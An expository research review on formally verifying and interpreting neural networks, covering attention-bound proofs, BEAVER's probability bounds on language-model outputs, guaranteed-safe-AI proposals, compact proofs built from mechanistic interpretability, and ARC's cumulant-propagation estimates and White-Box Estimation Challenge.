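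Another awkward step is softmax, which turns attention scores into weights for an average. Suppose a picture has 16 patches and the verifier knows only a range for each score. The lowest possible average occurs when every score is at one end of its range, which leaves 65,536 combinations. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that checking 17 of them is enough. The verifier sorts the patches by value and tries every cut-off, giving the patches below it their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest.

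In tests of this method on small classifiers, each pixel could change by up to 0.03. For a network that only distinguishes 0s from 1s, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. For a similar network that recognises all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds the outputs of single attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 of them. Ataei let every token's vector move slightly and compared each proven bound with the most extreme output that a search could find. When vectors moved by 0.2% of their length, the bound never exceeded the search's result by more than 10% of the output's range. At 1%, only 37% of the bounds were that close, and CROWN's bounds were typically too high by about twice the range.

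Ataei also proves that the exact problem is NP-hard for a single head with just two tokens, if each number in the tokens' vectors can vary within its own interval. The problem becomes tractable if the changes come from a fixed list of replacement tokens, which is closer to how people alter text. These results apply to one head and don't extend to the whole model's output.

### Bounds on a language model's answers

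Wadhwa and colleagues handle much larger models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, by considering one prompt at a time. Their program, BEAVER, runs the model and bounds the probability that its answer passes a check. Each forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token. BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished answer and checks each answer once it is complete. Suppose answers with a total probability of 0.7 have passed and answers with a total probability of 0.2 have failed. The unexplored answers account for the other 0.1, so the chance of passing is between 0.7 and 0.8. This interval is certain to contain the true value, whereas an estimate from random samples could miss it.

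They call a prompt risky if the chance of a violation is provably above 10%, and safe if it is provably at most 10%. These are the results for 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, with answers of up to 32 tokens:

| Model | Safe | Risky | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 142 | 54 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B | 74 | 93 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 279 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. "Safe" is a weak label here, since a 10% chance of toxic text would be far too high for most products. To prove that the chance is below one in a million, BEAVER would have to find passing answers whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999%. This quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

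The method seems better suited to showing that a model is unsafe. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their prompts at random from a large set of adversarial prompts, so they could combine the proofs with ordinary statistics. With 95% confidence, each of the five models they tested is risky on at least 42% of the privacy prompts in that set.

BEAVER was also used on two models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the reasoning contained draft code that passed a security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

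### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes including the AI system's environment in the proof, which requires three components. A *world model* describes how the environment behaves, a *safety specification* defines what must not happen in it, and a *verifier* either proves that the system meets the specification in that world model or gives a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

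Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. In the world model, people can walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and the specification is that the robot never touches anyone while moving. While stopping, the robot travels 0.25 metres and a person travels at most 1.5 metres. A robot that starts braking whenever someone comes within 1.75 metres therefore meets the specification, as long as its sensors and brakes work as modelled.

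Critics doubt that this can work far beyond such simple settings. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The specification is as much of a problem. A robot proven never to touch anyone can still block a fire exit, and "causes no harm" is no easier to write down than "does not deceive".

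One reply, already in the proposal, is that the world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and should overestimate what could happen where the modellers are unsure. This is a good answer for the robot, but overestimating can severely restrict what it does. If people might run at 10 metres per second, the robot has to brake whenever anyone is within 5.25 metres, so it would hardly move in a busy warehouse. For an AI system that advises millions of people, a cautious enough model might rule out almost everything useful.

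Supporters also argue that AI will make formal proofs easy to produce, and that stronger attackers will make them necessary. AI systems have since become very good at writing computer-checked proofs. That helps with the verifier, but nobody can tell from the mathematics alone whether the world model left something out. It is also not yet possible to verify the AI system itself if it is a large language model. The 2026 proofs above cover at most six layers or single attention heads, and none includes a model of the outside world.

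A more modest plan is to have AI write ordinary software and prove it correct. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports this, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, and thinks building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### Combining proofs with tests

Engineers can usually use both proofs and tests. Chip designers often prove properties of smaller parts, such as a circuit for division, and run randomised tests on the larger design.

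Certifiers of a collision avoidance network could use a proof to decide where to test. If the proof rules out dangerous advice in 99% of encounters between aircraft, engineers can concentrate their tests on the other 1%. If 3,000 random encounters of that kind produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 for those encounters and 1 in 100,000 overall. Without the proof, establishing the same overall limit would take 300,000 tests. But the calculation relies on the 99% figure, which has to come from flight data. It also assumes that the sensors and the onboard computer behave as the proof requires, so engineers still need to test the complete system in some of the encounters the proof covers.

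The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for machine learning in aviation. Its guidance covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Its first proposed regulation followed in November 2025 and deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A proof about a network could support the case for assurance, but it can't establish how pilots will respond to the network's advice.

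*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March and the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released further draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, or advanced automation. At that level, the human user may be remote or absent, so there may be nobody there to catch a mistake that both the proof and the tests missed.

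## Can the algorithm in the weights be read and turned into a proof?

A general-purpose verifier calculates bounds layer by layer, without using knowledge of how the network does its task. Someone who knew the method the network had learned might prove the same property with far less calculation. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find that method by translating a network's weights into steps that people can follow.

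### Reading a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no ReLU layer. It takes the four numbers as tokens and outputs its answer at the last token.

A matrix E turns each token into a list of 32 numbers. Two more matrices, Q and K, determine how strongly the last token attends to each of the four. Leaving aside the tokens' positions and a constant factor, the scores for every pair of tokens are the entries of one product:

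attention table = E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ

The entry in row 7 and column 23 is the score for attending to a 23 when the last token is 7. The softmax step makes each token's share of attention proportional to the exponential of its score. The head then averages what it reads from the tokens, weighted by these shares. The matrices V and O determine what it reads, and U converts the result into a score for each possible answer. A second product therefore shows how much attending to one number raises the score of each answer:

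copying table = E V O U

Both tables come from multiplying weights, with no forward pass, and together they show that the network attends to the largest number and copies it. In the attention table, the rows are nearly identical, so the last token hardly affects what the head attends to. The scores rise steadily from left to right, and on average each number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number below it. In the copying table, the largest entries are nearly all on the diagonal, so attending to a 23 mainly raises the score of the answer 23.

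The factor of 3.44 is barely large enough. If the input is one 23 and three 22s, the 22s together get 3/3.44, or 0.87, times as much attention as the 23, so the network correctly answers 23 by a narrow margin. With a factor below 3, it would tend to answer 22.

### Why larger models are harder to read

A second attention layer takes in mixtures of tokens produced by the first layer, rather than single tokens. One can still multiply out each route through the heads, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a route can pass through any one head in a layer or skip the layer, so there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes.

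GPT-2 also has layers of hidden units between the attention layers, and nobody can multiply their activation functions into a table. The units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, *superposition*, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that when researchers find a computation behind some behaviour, they often can't tell whether it is sufficient or only one of several that produce the behaviour together.

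### Training a model to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models with very few connections to make their circuits easier to understand. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its answers. The part that remained, called a *circuit*, had about one sixteenth as many connections as in an ordinary model with the same loss. (This search runs the model many times, so it isn't static inspection.)

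The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark, then copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation predicted failures on inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit, which is good evidence for it.

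However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think these models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

Most of the surviving weights are also still unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters. They switched the weight off wherever the rule did not apply, and separately wherever it did. A rule passed if the weight kept at least three quarters of its effect in the first case and at most a quarter in the second. On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary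 language model.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Other researchers leave the model as it is and split its weight matrices into simpler ones that add up to the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They divided 24 matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. About 10,000 of the pieces had any effect, and on average only 205 mattered for any one token.

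A training process finds the pieces by rewarding splits in which few pieces matter for each token and the rest can be switched off, in any combination, without changing the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues developed an earlier version in 2025, but nobody had applied it to a whole language model.

The pieces don't fully replace the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that supposedly mattered, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the same as the original model's loss after 8% to 12% of its training. They also used a search to choose which of the supposedly irrelevant pieces to switch off. A short search did moderate damage, but a longer one changed the predictions drastically. So a piece that seems irrelevant on some input may matter in combination with others.

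Splitting a matrix also raises a question that the weights can't settle, because there are many ways to do it. For example:

| Matrix | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|
| Rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) | Rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Rows (½, ½) and (½, ½) | Rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½) |

Both pairs add up to the same matrix, and every piece has rank one. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses the model's activations to choose between such splits. The paper compares its method with others on one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion weights. Each split took 2 billion tokens of training.

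The comparison by Cao and colleagues casts doubt on Bushnaq and colleagues' claim, made when they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that their approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with pieces found by their own method, but only 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with pieces found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Cao and colleagues' method also did clearly better on the model with 8 billion weights, though they ran the comparison themselves and on only one matrix per model.

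### From an algorithm to a proof

Gross and colleagues used what they had read in the weights to prove how accurate their transformers are. Each transformer has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy. That accuracy averaged 99.92% over 151 transformers trained from different random starts.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 23, the last is 7, and the other two are 5 and 11. If the network answers correctly when the other two are both 5, and also when they are both 11, then it must answer correctly when they are 5 and 11. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers, although the full argument also has to account for the numbers' positions.

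Even shorter proofs rely on more of the algorithm. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so a proof can assume the worst about what the head copies from them instead of checking each one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all, including 100 variations on these shorter proofs. These are the average results for some of them:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
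|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the bound it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Its advantage would grow with longer inputs. With ten numbers instead of four, running every input would take over a hundred billion times as long, while the second proof would take about six times as long. Gross and colleagues also trained 604 networks on inputs of other lengths to check that the approach still works.

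The averaging trick avoids a loss of information that also affects interval arithmetic. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of f + g, where f equals y, g equals −y, and y is either 0 or 10. The sum is always 0. But the smallest f is 0 and the smallest g is −10, so bounding them separately gives −10. The trick moves the part of g that depends on y to f before taking either minimum, which gives the correct answer of 0. On the transformers, it doubled the accuracy the short proof could guarantee.

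The bounds give little information about rare failures. The second proof leaves nearly 800,000 inputs unproved on average, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong.

### Small errors that compound

The shortest proofs treat the attention table as one simple pattern in which scores depend only on the number attended to. This is nearly right, since the main pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next one. These proofs gave tighter bounds for networks whose tables were closer to a single pattern, so the accuracy of the explanation affects how tight the bound is.

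But the table is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out takes time. Gross and colleagues tried to save that time by approximating each matrix separately. Each approximation leaves a small error with no visible structure, and a proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

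The same thing happens with a simple sum. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1. If the signs could be anything, the only safe bound is 100. As with interval bounds, the problem gets worse with depth.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, goes further in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, arguing that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks because it is so hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no reason to expect anything else. ARC would rather assume that unexplained errors behave like random ones, which gives an estimate instead of a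 proof.

Later work has extended the proofs to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the ReLU layer that earlier studies had left as a black box in networks that add numbers on a clock face. Two papers from 2026 prove claims about circuits instead of accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing verifiers to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model over a whole region of inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit would stay the same under limited changes to the data used to find it, though the circuit can still be an incomplete explanation.

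### When two explanations fit one network

Suppose two hidden units both output 1 for pictures of dogs and 0 for everything else, and the network answers "dog" if their sum is above 0.5. Either unit alone is enough to produce the right answers. Two researchers looking for the smallest sufficient circuit could find different units, and both units would pass the usual test of removing everything else.

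Researchers have also reached different explanations of networks that combine permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. Given two reorderings, the network must output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both in turn. One group concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Another group studied the same model and concluded that it sorts the reorderings into certain classes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the two accounts as inconsistent, although both had seemed valid.

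Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to examine this dispute. They trained 100 such networks and developed a third explanation that includes the patterns both groups had noticed. Proofs based on it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and checking them took about a third as long as running the network on every input. The explanation based on classes gave no accuracy guarantee for any network. The explanation based on matrix multiplication did not describe the full algorithm because it left the ReLU step unexplained.

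The third explanation also failed completely for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues examined these and found that many did not work the way the explanation assumed. The more usual kind of test, which changes a network's activations and observes the output, had been less informative. When Wu and colleagues repeated the second group's tests on a network that could not be using the classes as described, the results still supported the second group's explanation.

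Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using such proofs to compare explanations, because this method favors explanations that are both accurate and brief. (Jaburi also worked on the permutation networks.) But a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because someone may have translated the explanation into mathematics incorrectly.

A successful proof also doesn't show that its explanation is the only one. In the dog example, someone can prove that the network recognises dogs, either by following the first unit and noting that the second never goes below 0, or with an equally short proof that follows the second unit. Both proofs are correct and establish the same fact about the network's answers. Having more than one explanation doesn't weaken a guarantee about behaviour, because a sound proof doesn't assume that the explanation is correct. But it is a problem for someone who wants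 to know which mechanism the network "really" uses, for instance to remove it.

### Counting surprises

ARC has another way to score explanations, which doesn't require a proof. *Surprise accounting* measures how many coincidences an explanation leaves in place:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains

The unit is the bit. An event with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads is 1 bit.

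ARC's example is a random-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible settings of its eight inputs. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each output, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Pointing this out takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 · log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits.

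| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third explanation is barely better than the second, because it uses 15 bits to save about 15. The last one shows that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so on every input one of them outputs TRUE.

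This score penalises an explanation that just lists every case, unless the network did memorise every case. It can also help decide when to stop looking. Training selects a network from among many worse ones, and that selection can be measured in bits too. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than that number of bits.

### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432 weights

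ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights that ARC offers as test cases for full understanding. ARC has spent the longest studying the models that take in a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has ten weights, handles lists of two numbers, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC explained it by dividing the possible inputs into regions where the output follows a simple linear formula. The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, and 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions. In two other regions the coefficients have to agree to within about one part in 2,000, which adds 22 bits. The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly about how much selection training had to do.

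A model for lists of three numbers has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions to check, and says it more or less understands this model.

The next model ARC studied closely has 432 weights, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check one by one, so ARC looked for units whose function it could identify. One unit stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. ARC could describe five of the 16 units this way, but most of the others have too many connections to describe like this. ARC also built a better network by hand, with 22 units and 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's units to it. ARC also could not use its partial understanding to estimate the trained model's accuracy as well as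 it could by running the model on random lists with the same amount of computing.

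## Can average behaviour be calculated instead of sampled?

For the small network from the start, unlike ARC's 432-weight model, calculation easily beats sampling. The small network computes

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose x1 and x2 are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

### The average, without a run

The upper unit's sum, x1 + x2, then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, and so does the lower unit's sum, x1 − x2. ReLU turns the negative half of each curve into 0. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is σ/√(2π). Here σ is √2, so each hidden unit averages 1/√π, and

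average of y = 2/√π ≈ 1.128

This is exact. The standard deviation of y is about 1.17, so averaging 10,000 random runs would give a typical error of 1.17/√10,000, or about 0.012. Reducing that error to 0.000001 would take more than a trillion runs.

### The chance of a large output

The mean of y is 1.128 and its variance is 1.363. A normally distributed variable with the same mean and variance would exceed 3 about 5.4% of the time, but y does so about 7.9% of the time.

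Splitting the network into cases gives the true figure. Both units are active when x2 lies between −x1 and x1. In that case y equals 2·x1, so x1 must exceed 1.5. Both conditions hold with probability 0.933 × 0.067, or 6.2%, where 0.933 is the chance that a standard normal number is below 1.5. The cases with only one active unit add another 1.7%.

The bell curve gives too low a figure because y never falls below 0 and has a long tail on the right. The gap widens further into the tail. The bell curve puts the chance that y exceeds 6 at 15 in a million, but the true chance is about 1,360 in a million, 90 times as high.

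In a deeper network, this affects averages too. Suppose the next layer has a unit that outputs 1 when y exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. That unit's average is the probability above, so calculating averages layer by layer requires knowing more about each layer than its means and variances.

### Cumulants

*Cumulants* are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three units' deviations from their means. When all three are the same unit, it measures how lopsided that unit's values are. The definitions get more complicated at higher orders, but for a bell curve every cumulant from the third order up is zero. The first two orders therefore give the best-fitting bell curve, and the higher orders give corrections to it.

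The third cumulant of y is about 1.85. The first correction to the chance that y exceeds 3 is one sixth of this, multiplied by a factor (here 0.109) that depends on the bell curve and the threshold:

0.054 + (1.85/6) · 0.109 ≈ 0.088

The true value is 0.079, so the correction overshoots, but the error has dropped from 0.025 to 0.009.

### One layer at a time

*Cumulant propagation* carries these numbers through a network. ARC introduced it in 2022, though simpler methods that carry only means and variances go back at least to the 1990s. Wu and colleagues developed the version used for ARC's estimates for untrained networks. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs. For standard normal inputs, the means are 0, the variances are 1 and all other cumulants are 0. The method then alternates between two steps.

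The matrix step is exact. Multiplying activations by a weight matrix W turns their means μ into Wμ and their covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. In the small network, the rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the formula gives a variance of 2 for each hidden unit's sum and a covariance of 0 between the two sums. Third cumulants are calculated with three copies of W, one for each unit involved, fourth cumulants with four, and so on.

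The activation step is approximate, because ReLU has a bend in it. The method replaces ReLU with its *Hermite expansion*, a sum of polynomials chosen to suit the bell curve with the same mean and variance as the sum entering the unit. If that sum, z, has mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5·z + 0.199·(z² − 1) − …

When z follows the bell curve, every term after the first averages to zero, so the average of ReLU(z) is the first term, 0.399. The later terms correct this average when z follows a different distribution. Cutting the series off at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error.

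The expansion also gives covariances. If two bell-shaped sums each have variance 1 and their covariance is c, their covariance after ReLU is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + …

When c is 0.1, the first term gives 0.025 and the full series gives about 0.0258. In a random network with n units in each layer (its *width*), the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, so for wide networks the first term is close to the full series.

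But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, so c is 1. The first term then gives 0.25 when the right answer is 0.341, and widening the network doesn't reduce the error. Wu and colleagues therefore handle cumulants separately when they involve the same unit more than once. In the second-order version, they calculate each variance exactly for a bell-shaped input and use the short series only for pairs of different units. When they removed this adjustment and a similar one from the algorithm, its error stopped shrinking as the network widened, and it was no longer competitive with sampling.

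### Where to stop

Somebody has to choose the highest order to track, K. The numbers to keep for each layer multiply quickly:

| K | What the method tracks | Highest-order cumulants at width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means, plus one number for the average variance | 256 |
| 2 | Also all variances and covariances | 65,536 |
| 3 | Also third cumulants | 17 million |
| 4 | Also fourth cumulants | 4.3 billion |

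(Many of the entries are repeats, since the order of the units makes no difference.)

Stopping early works because sums of many loosely related numbers have a nearly bell-shaped distribution. Suppose a unit adds 256 independent inputs, each divided by 16 to keep the total variance the same. The third cumulant of the sum is then 16 times smaller than that of a single input, and the fourth is 256 times smaller. Wu and colleagues show that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows.

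The basic algorithm's running time grows as nᴷ⁺¹. From the third order on, the cumulants can be stored in a factorised form, as products of smaller tables. This saves a factor of about n and gives the same answer, although the saving disappears in very deep networks.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let ε be the typical error that somebody is willing to accept, on a scale where the network's output has a variance of about 1. Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs, and each run takes about n² multiplications per layer. For a fixed number of layers, the computing time is therefore of the order of

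n²/ε² for sampling

n/ε² for factorised cumulant propagation

With a width of 1,000 and an ε of 0.001, that is a trillion operations against a billion, leaving constant factors aside.

The theorem requires the weights to be independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs to be standard normal. The number of layers must stay fixed while the width grows. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proof with more work. ε must shrink at least as fast as 1/n, but no faster than some fixed power of it. For larger errors, the theorem guarantees only that the method matches sampling.

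The condition on the weights is the most restrictive, because training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the algorithm doesn't identify which ones to keep.

The theorem also doesn't specify how wide a network has to be before calculation outperforms sampling, because it leaves the constant factors open. It doesn't provide the margin of error for a particular network that sampling does, so checking the accuracy of a calculated estimate may still require running the network.

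### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues did run their networks to check the estimates. They passed about 17 billion random inputs through each ReLU network and treated the average output as the true value. They then compared their algorithms with sampling, allowing each method the same number of arithmetic operations.

With two hidden layers, the best versions had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling. With four, they had between 10 and 100 times less. With eight, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. Two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results.

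The algorithm is less accurate in deeper networks because each layer's approximations feed into the next. For a network with L hidden layers, Wu and colleagues conjecture a squared error of at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the number of layers would multiply this limit by 8 for K = 3 and by 16 for K = 4. In narrow, deep networks, raising K can even make the algorithm less accurate. Sampling doesn't accumulate approximation errors in this way, because each run computes every layer exactly.

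They also tried *quasi-Monte Carlo* sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws. It beat ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

The comparison looks less favourable in running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a plainer account of the same work, reports that the algorithms often take longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy. They were still faster for networks with two hidden layers on Nvidia's B200 chips. The program spent most of its time on a small share of the arithmetic, which it handles inefficiently. The published counts of operations also leave out duplicate calculations that a better program would avoid. Wu and colleagues expect more programming work to fix this, which is plausible, but they haven't done it.

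### Events too rare to sample

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer of their four-layer networks with units that output 1 if their summed input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Each unit's average output is then the probability of a rare event. They used 205 random networks and tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took as much computation as 5,695 random runs.

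Sampling is almost useless here for probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, because the estimate will nearly always be 0. If an event happens once in a million inputs and occurs in one of the runs, the estimate will be 1 in 5,695, about 176 times too high. Because of these occasional large errors, always estimating 0 gives a smaller average squared error than sampling.

Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695, or about two in a million. It remained the best method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. Below that, no method did much better than answering "zero".

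Two other methods help explain cumulant propagation's advantage. The first used the sampled runs to fit a bell curve to each unit's sum, then took its estimate from the curve's tail, as in the 5.4% estimate for the small network. The second also estimated the third cumulant from the samples. It was more accurate than the first but less accurate than cumulant propagation, so including third cumulants helped, and calculating them worked better than estimating them from samples.

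### Training on a calculated loss

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 8 units to imitate a random network with hidden layers of 16. They calculated the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs over all standard normal inputs and adjusted the smaller network's weights to reduce it. Ordinary training would instead compare the outputs on a sample of inputs drawn at each step.

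The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with the same amount of arithmetic. One possible reason is that the network soon stops being random as it trains. Another is that a calculated estimate may be off in the same direction at every step, while sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps.

### An open contest

In 2026, ARC ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods, with over $150,000 in prizes. Its partner was AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests. According to AIcrowd, each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate the average activation of each unit in the last layer under standard normal inputs. Any method is allowed, including sampling. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. That share has a floor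 so that a poor estimate can't win by using very little compute.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers wrote that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. Phase 1 began in June with a harder problem than the warm-up round, using networks 256 units wide with 32 hidden layers instead of 8 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

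AIcrowd says in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling.

One simple variation is to run the network on pairs of inputs, x and −x. In the small network, the outputs for such a pair add up to |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|, which varies less than the sum of two independent outputs. Pairing cuts the number of runs needed for a given accuracy by almost half. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses a fixed set of inputs, the same for every network, designed to cover all directions evenly. This improved on plain sampling's score by a factor of 4.2.

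Team Puffi entered both kinds of method. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes an estimator based on Wu and colleagues' work, with some fitted constants, that scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the team reports a score of 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ for an entry that ran the network on an evenly spread set of inputs and then applied a calculated correction.

The correction combines the two approaches. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey written with help from a language model, reports that the team calculated the averages only as far as the ninth layer, where the calculation is still fairly accurate. They then used the difference between the calculated and sampled averages at that layer to adjust the final estimate. This lowered the squared error by 17.6%.

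The survey also contains some independent support for the conjecture about depth. Team Puffi found that the squared error grew roughly as the number of layers raised to the power 2.7 for K = 3 and 4.1 for K = 4. The conjectured powers are 3 and 4.

Phase 1 therefore went against ARC's expectation, at least for deep, narrow networks and the algorithms found so far. Methods that use evenly spread inputs still run the network, and *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count them as mechanistic. ARC still conjectures that some mechanistic estimate can always at least match random sampling, although the paper reports a counterexample to the stronger claim that one can always beat it.

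### Wider and shallower networks

For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 16 hidden layers of 1,024 units. AIcrowd says the aim was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio L/n fell from 1/8 to 1/64, so for K = 3 the conjectured limit on the squared error fell by a factor of 8³, or 512. The new budget again allowed about 65,000 runs per network, so the accuracy of sampling did not improve comparably.

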